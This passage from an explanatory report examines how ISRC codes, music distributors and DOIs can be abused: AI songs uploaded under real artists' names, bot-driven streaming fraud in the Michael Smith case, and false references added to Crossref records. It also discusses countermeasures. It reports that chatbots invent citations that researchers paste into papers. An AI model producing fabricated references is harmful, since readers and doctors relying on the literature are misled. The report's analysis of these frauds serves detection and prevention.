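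This would help the forgetful guitarist if the earlier distributor had submitted the album to SoundExchange, because the search would return the old codes and prevent a second set. But distributors do not always submit their data, and the search allows only very minor differences in the text. IFPI keeps the matching strict because a looser search could confuse two recordings with similar details and stop the owner of the second from getting a code. A recording can therefore get a duplicate code if the customer spells out a subtitle that the earlier entry left off.

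The search does not stop deliberate fraud. Suppose someone generates a song with an AI tool, gives it a new title and enters a famous singer as the artist. No such recording exists in the dataset, so the search finds nothing, and the service assigns a code and adds the false record to the public database. The customer is supposed to own the recording, but the form requires neither proof of ownership nor the audio. A thief could also get a code for another band's track by renaming it, because the search compares text. Audio fingerprinting could catch the stolen track if a copy of the original were on file. It would not catch the AI-generated song, which has no earlier recording to match, so someone would have to check with the singer.

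The false record may be more convincing because it is in the database. RIAA told the industry in 2020 to treat SoundExchange's data as authoritative, and a shop that finds that the title, artist and code match has little reason to look further, even though they match only because one person typed all three.

The service makes invented codes easier to detect. Its codes begin with VV, according to IFPI's *New Agency Code for use in Automated Assignment* (2025), and ISO's *International Standard Recording Code (ISRC)* (2019) requires every automatic assignment to go into a single searchable registry. New entries appear in the public database after about ten days. If a VV code on an older release is missing from the database, somebody probably made it up or IFPI removed it, and either is a reason for suspicion. A failed search is much weaker evidence against a code built from a prefix.

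Prefix holders and ISRC Managers can still assign codes outside the new service, and the announcement does not require them to search for an existing code first. Mass producers have little reason to switch, since a thousand codes would cost £1,500 online, while a US prefix at the 2013 price costs $80 and supplies up to 100,000 codes a year. According to the 2021 handbook, many Managers were expected to move to automatic assignment once it was available. If the big distributors did, the search would test their clients' promise that a recording has no code yet, but a ticked box would still be the only support for the claim to own it.

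## Impersonation and royalty fraud in music streaming

Musicians usually send songs to Spotify through distributors such as DistroKid and TuneCore, which often don't verify anyone's identity, according to Michigan Public's *Your favorite band has a new single?* (2025). An unchecked claim to own a recording can therefore pass through several companies and result in a payment.

### From upload to payment

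Suppose a singer called Ada Finch uploads a song. She enters the title, names herself as the artist and ticks a box to say that she owns the recording. The distributor assigns an ISRC from its own prefix. It has her audio file and payment details, but only her word that she owns the recording and is Ada Finch.

The distributor sends the file and its metadata to Spotify, Apple Music, Tidal and other services. Each service puts the song on Ada's artist page because the metadata names her. The service deals with the distributor rather than with Ada, so it relies on what the distributor tells it, and so far the distributor has only passed along what Ada said.

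Listeners then play the song. Each month, streaming services share their revenue with labels, artists, songwriters and publishers (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*). The money for the recording goes through the distributor to the account that uploaded it. Because the amount depends on the number of plays, the service also trusts that the accounts playing the song belong to real listeners, unless its fraud detection finds otherwise.

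Fake plays take money from other rights holders. If a streaming service shares $1 million in a month across 250 million plays, each play earns 0.4 cents. If bots add 10 million plays to that total, each play earns about 0.385 cents. The owner of the bots collects about $38,500, which the other rights holders lose between them.

### Copies that merged with a hit

By 2022, thieves had tried at least five times to hijack "Close Eyes", a track by an 18-year-old producer called DVRST. It had more than 155 million streams on Spotify and earned over $50,000 a month. The thieves uploaded their own copies of the audio, sometimes with the same artist name and album art. They exploited track linking, in which Spotify merged recordings it received from different sources. If a copy merged with the original, some of the hit's royalties could go to the copy's uploader.

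Spotify had good reasons to merge recordings. A song often comes out as a single, then on an album, and perhaps later on a soundtrack. A musician who signs to a label while a song is a hit usually changes distributor, and the label delivers the song again. Without a merge, the new version would start from zero plays when the play count mattered most.

Merging two versions of a track once required them to have the same ISRC and UPC, the barcode number for the release. This gave some protection against unauthorized merges because usually only the label and the distributor had reason to know the codes. The protection was weak, since anyone can look up an ISRC. Track linking let Spotify merge some files with identical audio even if their codes differed. This helped honest musicians whose songs had picked up two codes, but it also let thieves merge a copy with the original when the copy had a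 new, properly issued ISRC.

The different code would have been an unreliable warning that somebody else had delivered the file, because musicians who change distributors often get a second code too. The metadata sometimes gave a better clue. One copy of "Close Eyes" listed 1898 as the year of the song, which even a crude check would have rejected.

The victims did most of the work of stopping the copies. DVRST's label, Black 17 Media, had to watch for new copies and file a copyright claim against each one, and Spotify would then take it down. Royalties typically arrived about three months after the plays, so an attentive label could act before the thief was paid. Famous musicians had more protection. Strangers could not upload music under a name like Drake's, and audio-matching systems such as Audible Magic caught exact copies of prominent songs, though they could miss sped-up versions.

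Copyright claims could also be abused. Some artists filed them against tracks that did not infringe, out of spite or to promote their own songs with similar titles. Honest musicians, who could lose money to false uploads, could also have their tracks threatened by false claims.

### New songs on other people's pages

Instead of copying a hit, a fraudster can now use an AI music generator such as Suno or Udio to make a song in seconds and upload it under a real musician's name. In 2025 a song called "Water Spring Mountain" appeared on Spotify, Tidal and YouTube under the name of Here We Go Magic, an indie rock band that had released nothing since 2015. Its singer, Luke Temple, found out when people messaged him that it didn't sound like him. The same year, AI songs appeared on the pages of the defunct band Uncle Tupelo; the electronic producer Sophie, who died in 2021; and the country singer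 Blaze Foley, who died in 1989.

These are cases of false metadata: the ISRC belongs to the AI-made song, and only the artist's name in its record is false.

The British singer Ormella, who has about 83,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, released a live EP from her living room in January 2026. A few days later an AI song appeared on her page, and Spotify notified her fans of the new release. Chow (2026) reports in *AI Slop Is Flooding Streaming* that the song got about a thousand plays on its first day, worth a few dollars. The same song also appeared on another singer's pages, with a different title and artwork. At five dollars a page, a fraudster would need a thousand pages to make $5,000. Repeating a song across many pages makes the scheme more profitable but also easier to catch, because a service that compares audio across its whole catalogue can find one recording under several artists'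 names.

Hans (2026), in *Zo bescherm je je Spotify-profiel tegen AI-fakes*, points out that songs can reach the wrong artist's page by accident when two musicians share a name. An ISRC doesn't prevent this, because it identifies a recording and not a person. Hans gives the example of Moke, a band that stopped playing some time ago but whose page was still receiving releases from AI artists in November 2026.

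In *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music* (2026), the journalist Emanuel Maiberg tests how hard deliberate impersonation is by getting AI music onto a real artist's Spotify page, and calls it disturbingly easy. According to Begeek's *Spotify piégé par de faux morceaux IA sur de vraies pages d’artistes* (2026), a fraudster can pass for a real band by ticking the right boxes at a distributor, and the method also works on Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music.

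The distributor iMusician reports that by March 2026 Sony Music had asked streaming services to remove more than 135,000 AI songs that impersonated its artists, who include Beyoncé, Queen and Harry Styles. By October the total had passed 260,000, according to Technopolis News' *Spotify abre a todos os artistas sua ferramenta contra deepfakes* (2026). These figures are only a partial measure of impersonation, because they cover only the fakes Sony finds of its own artists. Musicians like Ormella and Temple rely mostly on fans to notice fakes.

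### Michael Smith's bot listeners

Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, faked listeners rather than impersonating an artist. From 2017 to 2024, he used AI to make hundreds of thousands of songs and had bots play them billions of times on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that he ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time.

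When police arrested Smith in September 2024, prosecutors said he had taken over $10 million (Fortune, 2024). He later agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. He pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026, and Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The maximum sentence was five years, and prosecutors had asked for nearly four. The department describes the case as its first criminal charge for AI-assisted streaming fraud.

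Smith needed so many songs because heavy plays on a few would have exposed him. McEvoy (2025), in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*, explains that fraudsters used to have bots play a few tracks over and over, and an unknown song with millions of streams was easy to spot. With AI they can upload far more songs and play each one only a few thousand times. Smith once estimated that his bots could generate 661,440 streams a day and over $1.2 million a year, Music Business Worldwide reports. That is about half a cent per play. Spread evenly over 200,000 songs, those streams would come to about three plays per song per day. The operation later grew, and in one month of 2023 the bots produced 80.9 million streams, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026), about four times the rate he had estimated.

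A stricter ISRC system would have done little to stop Smith's scheme. The recordings existed, and the scheme did not depend on passing them off as a famous singer's, so a registry could have checked every title and duration against the audio and found nothing wrong. Codes were also easy to get.

Several companies did become suspicious. A distributor flagged Smith's streams as abuse in March 2018 and warned him that October that it would remove his releases, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). Smith replied that this was "absolutely wrong and crazy". The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes some of the songwriters' and publishers' streaming royalties in the US, says it identified the fraud early, challenged Smith and withheld mechanical royalties from him, but his other royalties kept coming for years. A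 prosecutor told the court that Smith lied to streaming services when they queried his activity. Questioning him did not settle the matter, because he could repeat the lie.

Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had no real impact on artists or songwriters. That is hard to accept given how services share revenue, though the loss to each person was tiny. Smith took roughly a million dollars a year, which would have been about one dollar in every 20,000 of streaming revenue in 2024, when the total passed $20 billion. No individual musician could have noticed the loss, let alone traced it to Smith. By contrast, DVRST's label could see copies of its song, and Ormella's fans could hear that the track on her page wasn't hers.

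The US Copyright Office opened an inquiry into fake streams and stolen royalties within days of the sentencing (Houghton, 2026, *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud*).

### How many uploads and plays are fake

The best public figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service that uses its own software to detect fully AI-generated tracks among those it receives.

| Date | AI-made tracks per day | Share of daily uploads |
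|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 20,000 | 18% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% on the busiest days |

The June 2026 figures come from PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, which also reports that Deezer identified more than 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer had detected more than 42 million between launching the software and mid-October 2026. The difference implies about 100,000 a day in 2026, roughly in line with the daily figure.

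AI-made tracks attract 1 to 3 percent of plays on Deezer, and the company estimates that up to 85 percent of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. If both upper figures hold, fraudulent plays of AI tracks make up about 2.6 percent of all plays on Deezer. Deezer detects fake plays by looking for suspicious user behaviour, so it will count bots that imitate people well enough as genuine listeners. The 85 percent estimate also leaves out fake plays of music that people made.

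Listeners are not a dependable check either. In a survey by Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Deezer's own data show that 57 percent do have some (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Fans of one singer may recognise a fake, but people playing background music have little reason to wonder who made it.

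### Removals and distributor checks

Services respond partly by deleting or hiding tracks. Spotify removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in the year to September 2025. In October 2026 it reported taking 50 million tracks out of its recommendations, though it did not necessarily delete them (Holt, 2026, *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*). Deezer, which already excluded fake plays from its royalty calculations, announced in July 2026 that it would also delete fully AI-generated tracks that had been boosted with fake plays or had gone six months without a play.

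A fraudster whose song disappears can upload it again under a new title and get another code.

Limits on payment can do more, and they don't require anyone to decide whether a song is genuine. Under Deezer's rules, a user's plays beyond 1,000 a month earn much lower royalties. If Smith used 10,000 accounts for his 80.9 million streams in that month of 2023, each account averaged about 8,000 plays. Under Deezer's limit, only about one play in eight would have earned the full rate, and he would have needed about 80,000 accounts to earn it on every play.

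Distributors can also run "know your customer" checks to establish who is uploading. These checks help them trace fraudsters and refuse them further business, especially if distributors share what they find. Spotify, SoundCloud, TuneCore and other companies formed the Music Fights Fraud Alliance in 2023 to cooperate in this way. But knowing Ada Finch's legal name does not show that she owns the recording she uploads. Knowing who an uploader is may not prevent fraud either, since the distributor that warned Smith in 2018 already knew whom to contact.

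### Asking the named artist

On 24 March 2026 Spotify began testing Artist Profile Protection, which notifies artists when a distributor delivers music under their name and lets them keep it off their page. IFPI's online ISRC service never contacts the singer whose name a customer enters.

The named artist is a better person to ask than the uploader. Ormella knows whether she recorded a song and would be hurt by a false answer, whereas a fraudster knows the truth but profits from lying. Asking the uploader more questions only gives a fraudster more chances to lie. To get past Ormella, the fraudster would have to trick her, break into her account or hope that she doesn't respond.

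Spotify still has to know that it is asking the right person. For this it relies on the login to Spotify for Artists, which musicians and their teams use to manage their pages. Someone who takes over that account could approve fakes, so the safeguard depends on how well Spotify controls who gets access.

Artists who use the stricter "Block releases" setting also receive an artist key, a code they can give to distributors they trust. Spotify treats a release that arrives with the key as already approved. Unlike an ISRC, the key is secret, and Spotify can replace it if it leaks. But the key is not tied to a particular song, so it does not stop a distributor that has it from delivering the wrong track.

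The main weakness is how the feature treats artists who don't respond. Under Spotify's original rules, a release did not name the artist until the artist approved it. Spotify suggested the feature for people with common names and those not actively releasing music. By September 2026 Spotify had reversed the default, so a release went live under the artist's name unless the artist objected. It kept that default when it opened the feature to all artists on 17 November (Houghton, 2026, *Spotify Opens Artist Profile Protection to All Artists*).

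The change helps working musicians, who could otherwise miss their own release date by overlooking a notice, but it is worse for inactive ones. Under the original rules, Luke Temple could have turned the feature on once and forgotten about it. Now he has to read the notices and remove each fake no later than 28 days after it goes live. He has said that a band like his is a sensible target because its members may not be checking.

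Block releases keeps the old rule, which treats an artist's failure to respond as a refusal. Houghton reported that artists who want the setting can use it, but Spotify's help page still described it in late November as a test with a limited group, so some artists who want it may not have it. Spotify also warned that releases from some providers might not be eligible for removal or approval.

An estate or former label that manages a dead artist's page can approve or decline releases on the artist's behalf, but someone must have claimed the page and still be monitoring it. Artists who have not opted in, dead or alive, get no protection, so fraudsters can target any of them. Those who do opt in are protected only on Spotify. The distributor RouteNote points out that declining a release there does not stop it from appearing on other services.

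Approval by the named artist also works as a safeguard only if the fraudster names a real artist. In early 2026 the British songwriter Benedict Cork posted a clip of an unfinished song, "Something Kinda Strange", which got more than 100,000 plays on TikTok. Someone ran the clip through an AI music generator, which added a second verse and a bridge, and released the result under the name Eduardo Arguelles. Cork got it taken down after a few days. Artist Profile Protection would not have alerted him, because Spotify would have sought approval from Arguelles, the artist named on the release.

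## DOI: persistent links whose records publishers write

Scholars cite papers by DOI because ordinary web addresses stop working when a publisher redesigns its site or sells a journal. A DOI is also easier to test than an ISRC. A genuine ISRC can be missing from every public database, so a failed search proves little, but a DOI is a link that leads to either a page or an error. If a page opens, somebody registered the DOI. The publisher chose that page and wrote the record behind it, though, so the reader still depends on the publisher's honesty.

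### From click to page

The DOI 10.64000/1y3ve-3pw05 leads to a post on Crossref's blog, Amdekar's *Share your feedback on the new Crossref Member Practices* (2026). In the prefix, 10.64000, the 10 marks the string as a DOI, and 64000 belongs to the registrant, in this case Crossref itself. The registrant chooses the suffix, 1y3ve-3pw05. Crossref used a string with no meaning, while many journals build theirs from an abbreviated title, a year and a running number.

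The DOI Foundation, a non-profit organisation dating from the late 1990s, maintains the rules and runs the service that looks up DOIs. It appoints the registration agencies, which mostly serve particular communities. Publishers founded Crossref in 2000 to link the references in journal articles, and by August 2026 it held 185 million records (Crossref, 2026). DataCite, founded in 2009, mainly serves universities and repositories that want DOIs for datasets and other research material. Other agencies cover areas such as Japanese scholarship or film and television. A DOI's appearance doesn't show which agency registered it, and a search of Crossref's database alone will miss genuine DOIs from DataCite. The DOI Foundation has a lookup tool that names the agency.

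When someone clicks a DOI, the browser sends the whole string to the DOI Foundation's resolver. The resolver finds the web address that the registrant last supplied and redirects the browser to it. When a publisher moves its site, it gives its registration agency the new addresses, and old citations keep working without anyone editing them. Crossref's DOIs resolve about 1.4 billion times a month, according to Crossref's *Building, refining, and connecting* (2026).

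The resolver does not open the page or compare it with the record, so a click can fail in two ways. If the resolver cannot find the DOI, nobody has registered that string. If it finds the DOI but the publisher's site reports a missing page, the DOI is genuine and the publisher has failed to maintain it. Crossref's (2025) membership terms let a member register a paper as soon as practicable after putting it online, so the DOI on a paper that came out yesterday may not be registered yet.

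### Links that outlive the paper

A registered DOI is meant to be permanent. In August 2026 Crossref released a draft of its Member Practices for comment. These are the standards of conduct it will expect of members. Under the draft, an item keeps its DOI, and nobody should register a second one for it, even when the journal moves to a new publisher.

A publisher that retracts or withdraws a paper must replace it with a page stating that it is gone. The publisher also registers a separate DOI for the notice, links the notice to the original, and marks the change in the original's metadata. Someone who clicks a ten-year-old citation can therefore learn that the paper has since been retracted. The ISBN on a withdrawn book provides no such warning.

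Redirection helps only while some copy of the paper survives. Crossref's terms require members to use their best efforts to have an outside archive preserve their content. If a member permanently stops hosting its papers, Crossref may point the DOIs to the archive or to its own "Defunct DOI" page. Eve (2026), a scholar of academic publishing, complained that the draft Member Practices contain nothing about digital preservation, which he called the only bedrock of Crossref's claim to persistence. He is right about the draft. The terms still cover archiving, but "best efforts" is a weak requirement, and Crossref does not ask for proof of an archive when it checks new members. Crossref acknowledges that links do not last by themselves. At its 2026 annual meeting, its executive director, Ed Pentz, described persistence as a matter of governance, long-term money and stewardship, according to Crossref's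 *Good infrastructure is patient work* (2026).

### Permission from the previous publisher

When a journal changes publisher, the new publisher takes over the existing DOIs and can change their metadata and web addresses. The DOIs still carry the old publisher's prefix. As with ISBNs and ISRCs, the prefix shows who registered the item, who may no longer be responsible for it.

Crossref makes this transfer only with the permission of the member that holds the title in Crossref's system. Suppose a learned society hires a company to publish its journal, the company registers the articles, and the society later moves the journal elsewhere. The society cannot get control of the DOIs by showing Crossref that it owns the journal, because Crossref says it has no way to confirm who owns a title or who currently has the legal right to publish it. Crossref can contact the old publisher and expects an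 answer within a week, but if the old publisher refuses, Crossref leaves the title with that publisher and follows its policy for ownership disputes.

Cases like the society's are probably common. In a poll at Crossref's May 2026 community calls, 45 percent of respondents said they owned some of the journals they registered and published others for other owners.

The permission rule stops a stranger from taking over a journal's DOIs by claiming to have bought the journal. But it also favours whoever registered first, whether or not they had the right to. Once one member has registered content under a title, no other member can register content under exactly the same title without a transfer. Slightly different titles are still allowed, and the makers of cloned journals take advantage of this.

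### What Crossref checks when an organisation joins

Crossref admits organisations that produce "professional and scholarly materials", a phrase it interprets broadly enough to include banks and museums as well as publishers. Its 2022 post *ISR part two* describes how staff check applications. They ask whether the applicant seems able to meet a member's obligations and whether sanctions law allows Crossref to accept it. They check that Crossref has not expelled the applicant before and that the applicant has not misrepresented itself, for example about its location. They also look for an existing membership held by the applicant or an affiliate, mainly so that related organisations can share one fee.

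In the year before that post, Crossref admitted 2,322 members and declined 39 applications. One organisation that Crossref had expelled in 2019 was effectively behind 34 of the 39, leaving five other refusals. An expelled publisher may therefore keep reapplying, and staff can recognise some of its applications. It is unclear from these figures how many got through under names that nobody recognised.

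Joining costs little. Since January 2026 an organisation whose annual revenue and expenses are both under $1,000 has paid $200 a year, and registering a journal article costs $1. A very small publisher could register a thousand articles in a year for $1,200, about the price of a thousand American ISBNs. Members in some poorer countries pay nothing. From January 2027 registering an article will cost 95 cents, and works more than two full years old will be free. This should bring many old papers into the system, though it also gives dishonest publishers a small reason to backdate new ones.

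Almost 58 percent of the new members in the 2022 figures joined through a sponsor, an organisation that pays Crossref's fees on behalf of a group of members and often registers their papers too. This adds another layer of trust, since Crossref relies on the sponsor, which relies on the publisher, which relies on the author.

After admission, members write the records. They promise to register only content they have the legal right to register, to describe it accurately, to keep its links working, and to correct errors that Crossref reports to them. By late 2026 Crossref had more than 26,500 members in 171 countries, according to its home page (Crossref, 2026), and they were registering about 37,000 records a day. Crossref's staff are not responsible for reading the papers, and could not read that many.

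### The case for low barriers

Crossref deliberately keeps its barriers to membership low and does not assess the quality of what its members publish. In its August consultation post, Crossref (2026) describes a DOI as "not a mark of quality or endorsement". A DOI and its record confirm that somebody has published an item, link to it, and identify the organisation responsible.

Crossref's main argument for openness is fairness to new publishers. If people regard joining Crossref as good practice, a new journal has to join to show that it follows good practice, and it couldn't do so if Crossref admitted only journals that had already proved themselves. This matters most for small publishers outside the rich countries. About 3,000 members joined in the year to May 2026, 54 percent of them in Asia, and 40 percent of new members since January joined under the $200 tier.

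Crossref also argues that it lacks the expertise to judge publishers, and that admitting bad ones produces evidence against them because their public records show what they publish, whom they cite and how they describe themselves. This works for abuses that leave a trace in the metadata, if somebody looks. But a journal that takes an author's fee, promises peer review and publishes the paper unread may have flawless metadata.

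Critics object that many readers and universities see a working DOI as a sign that a journal is respectable, and that a dubious publisher can buy this appearance for a few hundred dollars. Crossref cannot correct the impression by repeating that a DOI is not an endorsement, because the people who most need to hear this rarely read its blog. Researchers have also repeatedly asked Crossref what it can do about members who behave badly.

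Eve objected to a different part of Crossref's position. He thought its refusal to get involved in individual cases of misconduct made the new standards "all a bit pointless". That goes too far, because Crossref passes on complaints about false authors and expects the publisher to deal with them, and a policy aimed at patterns of misconduct can still stop a publisher that routinely deceives people. But a researcher who finds a single fake paper under her name still depends on the publisher's cooperation.

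Stricter admission would not necessarily stop bad publishers either. China's restrictions on book numbers created a market in which licensed publishers sell them to everyone else. The draft Member Practices forbid members to resell DOI registration, but members would be more tempted to do so if fewer organisations could register DOIs themselves. Crossref would do better to use its limited staff time to remove members who cheat, provided that it follows through.

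### Contact, suspension and revocation

Crossref sets out four steps for dealing with a member that breaks the membership terms:

1. Staff contact the member to confirm the problem and try to solve it together.
2. If that doesn't work in reasonable time, Crossref suspends the member's access, so that it can neither register new DOIs nor update its existing ones.
3. If the problem persists, Crossref revokes the membership.
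4. Crossref adds the organisation to its record of revoked members.

When Crossref revokes a membership, the former member can't register new DOIs, but its old ones keep working because other people's papers cite them. Crossref keeps the records, and the former member must still maintain its landing pages and metadata. Crossref has little means of enforcing this, since it can no longer threaten to revoke the membership. A suspended member has the same duty but no access to make the updates, so it presumably has to ask Crossref's staff.

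Crossref expels far more members for unpaid bills than for misconduct. In March 2022 it expelled about 140 of its roughly 17,000 members over unpaid invoices. It expelled only a handful for misconduct between the first such case, in 2019, and autumn 2022.

Crossref's new membership terms took effect on 11 July 2025, after a board vote that March. Crossref could already expel a member for lying in its application or for fraudulent use of identifiers or metadata. The new terms add misrepresentation in a member's continuing practices and "misleading" use or creation of identifiers, which should be easier to establish than fraud. They also remove a safeguard, the requirement that a board committee review every permanent expulsion within ten days unless it was for non-payment. Now the board sets the standards, staff apply them, and the member can request a review, according to Crossref's notice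 of the changes (2025). Crossref's *Member Practices* (2025) still describes revocation as a board decision, so it is unclear how far staff can go alone.

The new terms also oblige members to follow the Member Practices on Crossref's website. For more than a year, the site had only a page explaining that a group of experts would write them. Crossref wanted the practices because it was receiving more complaints about members' general conduct, and its rules dealt mainly with metadata. The working group it convened in January 2026 was also supposed to keep the standards achievable for small publishers, according to Crossref's *Member Practices Working Group*.

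### The draft rules of August 2026

Most of the prohibitions in the draft concern deception. Members may not operate a paper mill (a business that produces papers for sale) or sell authorship or references. They may not falsely claim an impact factor, a widely used measure of how often a journal is cited. A journal may publish without peer review, but it must say so on its website.

Crossref also proposes to ban shell registrants, which are separate legal entities that owners set up to hide the links between them. Publishing through several companies would remain acceptable, so Crossref would have to show that the owners meant to conceal the connection. Other rules forbid registering DOIs for journals that copy another journal's identity, and adding references to an article's record when they are not in the article.

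Authors and editors must be real people who made a genuine contribution, and the draft cites publishing-ethics guidance that bars AI systems from authorship. If someone writes from an institutional email address and credibly denies having written a paper, Crossref expects the publisher to retract it. Spotify's Artist Profile Protection also relies on the person named to object, but it alerts artists when a release arrives. The draft includes no such alert from Crossref, so a professor whose name is on a fake paper has to find it herself.

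Members could comment until 9 October 2026, and Crossref planned a board vote in November and publication in December. As of 1 December, its blog had no post on a final version, and the newest post, Obanda's *The web deposit form is planning its retirement* (2026), was about replacing an online form. Until the board approves a final text, Crossref has to rely on the grounds for expulsion in the 2025 terms.

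### DOIs that nobody registered

Resolution is best at catching invented identifiers. A journal that never joined Crossref can print strings that look like DOIs under its articles, and readers will see no difference from real ones until they click and the link fails. Crossref's terms treat publishing unregistered DOIs as a breach, but Crossref can enforce those terms only against members.

The same test helps with references that AI systems make up. Chatbots can cite papers that do not exist, with believable authors, titles and journals, and researchers paste these citations into their own work. Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues audited millions of papers in arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, and estimated that the papers contained 146,900 such citations in 2025 alone, according to Mind Matters' *Bogus AI-gen citations are multiplying rapidly in research* (2026). The false citations were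 spread over many papers, with a few in each, which suggests that many authors were using AI without checking its output.

Any estimate of this kind has to separate invented references from real ones that can't be found because the author misspelled the title or cited a local report that no database covers. The trend still supports the AI explanation. A separate analysis of 97 million references found that the rate of fabrication in 2025 was more than 12 times the rate in 2023, and researchers are unlikely to have become that much more careless in two years without new tools. According to Mind Matters, the cases included 28 clinical-trial studies and 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments.

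The 146,900 references cite works that do not exist, but not all of them include false DOIs. Suppose a chatbot invents a paper on the winter diet of urban foxes. If it gives no DOI, the reader has to search for the title. If it makes up a DOI, the resolver will probably report that the DOI does not exist, unless the journal numbers its papers in sequence, in which case the made-up suffix may belong to another article. If it attaches a real DOI that belongs to another work, such as 10.64000/1y3ve-3pw05, the link opens Crossref's post about its member rules, and the reader has to notice that this is not the cited paper.

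Crossref's records are free to use, so a publisher's software can fetch the title registered for each DOI in a reference list and flag any reference whose title doesn't match. Crossref's members can run this check when they add DOIs to the references in the papers they publish, which they are required to do. A reference with no DOI is harder to judge, because many genuine books and reports have none. The free registration of older works from January 2027 should fill some of those gaps, which would make a missing DOI stronger evidence that a reference is fake.

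arXiv has begun imposing one-year posting bans on researchers whose submissions contain references that an AI system made up. This penalises the people best placed to check the references. Crossref could not impose such a ban, because its members are organisations and it has no direct authority over most authors.

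## False citations inserted into Crossref records

A publisher can add references to a paper's Crossref record that do not appear in the paper. Services that count citations include them, but readers never see them. This makes them harder to notice than references made up by a chatbot, which appear in the paper, where any reader can try to look them up. *Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to document this form of false metadata.

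### How a false reference gets counted

When a publisher registers an article, it usually sends Crossref the reference list along with the title and authors. Crossref turns the references into citation links from the article to the works it cites. If the publisher hasn't supplied a cited work's DOI, Crossref's software tries to match the reference to a registered work. A paper's citation count at Crossref is the number of links that point to it. Crossref had more than two billion of these links by May 2026.

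Other services, including SpringerLink, The Lens and Dimensions (a large database of research publications), copy Crossref's data. OpenAlex, a free database that supplies the open edition of the Leiden Ranking of universities, also draws on Crossref. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, point out that Crossref does not clean what publishers send. A citation that somebody at a publisher adds to a file can therefore affect a university ranking even if nobody along the way has opened the paper.

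Publishers can also resubmit a record as often as they like. Honest publishers need this to fix mistakes, but it means false references can be added to an accurate record years after publication.

### A paper with more citations than downloads

In 2022 Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, looked into a paper that a screening program had flagged for "tortured phrases", strange rewordings of standard terms that can signal disguised copying. The paper had been online for less than two months, and its web page showed 107 citations but only 62 downloads. Google Scholar had found one citation at most. Retraction Watch's *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers and make for fake metrics* (2023) reports that Cabanac thought this odd because Google Scholar usually overestimates citations. Google Scholar takes its references from the text of papers,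 so adding false references to a Crossref record does not affect its counts.

Most of the citations came from three journals published by Technoscience Academy, an open-access publisher in Gujarat, India. Cabanac's group opened the articles listed as citing the paper and found no mention of it.

| Source | References listed | Genuine references |
|---|---|---|
| The article itself (PDF and web page) | 7 | 7 |
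| Crossref | 47 | 7 |
| Dimensions | 13 | 0 |

Somebody had added 40 false references to the article's seven genuine ones. Dimensions dropped all seven genuine references and kept 13 of the false ones. Dimensions can list a reference only if it can match it to a publication in its database, and matching often fails when details are missing or mistyped. The false references were well formed, which probably helped them match.

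Besançon and colleagues compared the number of references on the publisher's site with the number at Crossref for each of the 3,506 articles in the three journals. The counts matched for 3,203 articles, while Crossref had fewer references for 73 and more for 230. Those 230 articles listed 4,426 references on the site and 10,404 at Crossref, a surplus of 5,978, or about 26 per article. The surplus is 9.1 percent of the 65,836 references registered for the three journals.

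The surplus references mostly benefited a few researchers and journals. One researcher gained 3,103 citations and another 1,564. One of the publisher's own journals gained 826, and two cloned journals, which imitate real ones, gained 537 and 428. These counts overlap because a reference can name both a researcher and a journal. They do not show who added the references or whether the two researchers knew about them.

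The figure of 5,978 is only an approximate count of fraudulent references, and it could be too high or too low. Comparing lengths misses false references that replace genuine ones. For the example article, Dimensions listed only six more references than the article did, although all 13 were false. But some of the surplus looks like carelessness. The publisher had registered one article's 150 references twice and another's 27 references four times, which accounts for 231 of the 5,978. Those repeats raised nobody's citation count, because Dimensions counted each reference at most once. The concentration on two researchers is better evidence of intent than the total.

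Dimensions had at least 1,016 surplus references for these journals, about a sixth of the surplus at Crossref. It had also lost at least 24,712 of the 60,635 references that the articles contained. Ordinary data loss therefore changed these journals' citations far more than fraud did. But the losses were spread across everyone the articles cited, and the surplus references mainly benefited a few people.

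### 80,205 references to one journal

The second case was discovered because a citation count of 237 looked wrong. A user of Crossref's data reported the mismatch, and then Cabanac's group did too. Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), this time working with Crossref's data science team, traced the false citations to the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology*, an open-access journal based in Jaipur. They found 80,205 false references in 2,782 of its records, or about 29 per record, all citing the journal itself.

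One paper gained 6,059 citations although only 2,782 records were padded, so many records must have listed it more than once. A service that counts each citing article only once would have credited it with at most 2,782. Some of the false citations reached other services, according to Times Higher Education's *Open-access journal sanctioned over metadata 'manipulations'* (2025). At the peak of the practice, the journal's articles carried an average of 73 false references each. Some of these references were to papers published only six days earlier, and one was to a paper published the same day.

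The journal blamed a clerical error and said that it had fired the supervisor of the employee responsible. It also complained that Crossref "does not want to understand". An innocent explanation is possible, since Technoscience Academy's repeated lists show that publishers do send Crossref faulty files. A faulty template could have favoured the journal, for example by pasting its own recent papers into every new record. But the journal did not describe such a fault, and it conceded that someone on its team may have been involved. Crossref concluded that someone had intended to manipulate the citation record. The researchers who studied the case thought the articles' writers were unlikely to be responsible, because only the journal's own papers benefited.

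### Three ways to compare a record with its paper

Besançon and colleagues used the 80,205 references to test three automatic detection methods. The simplest compares the number of references in the record with the number in the PDF. The second checks whether the last reference in the record also appears in the paper, because a cheat is likely to add new references at the end. The third searches the paper for text matching each registered reference.

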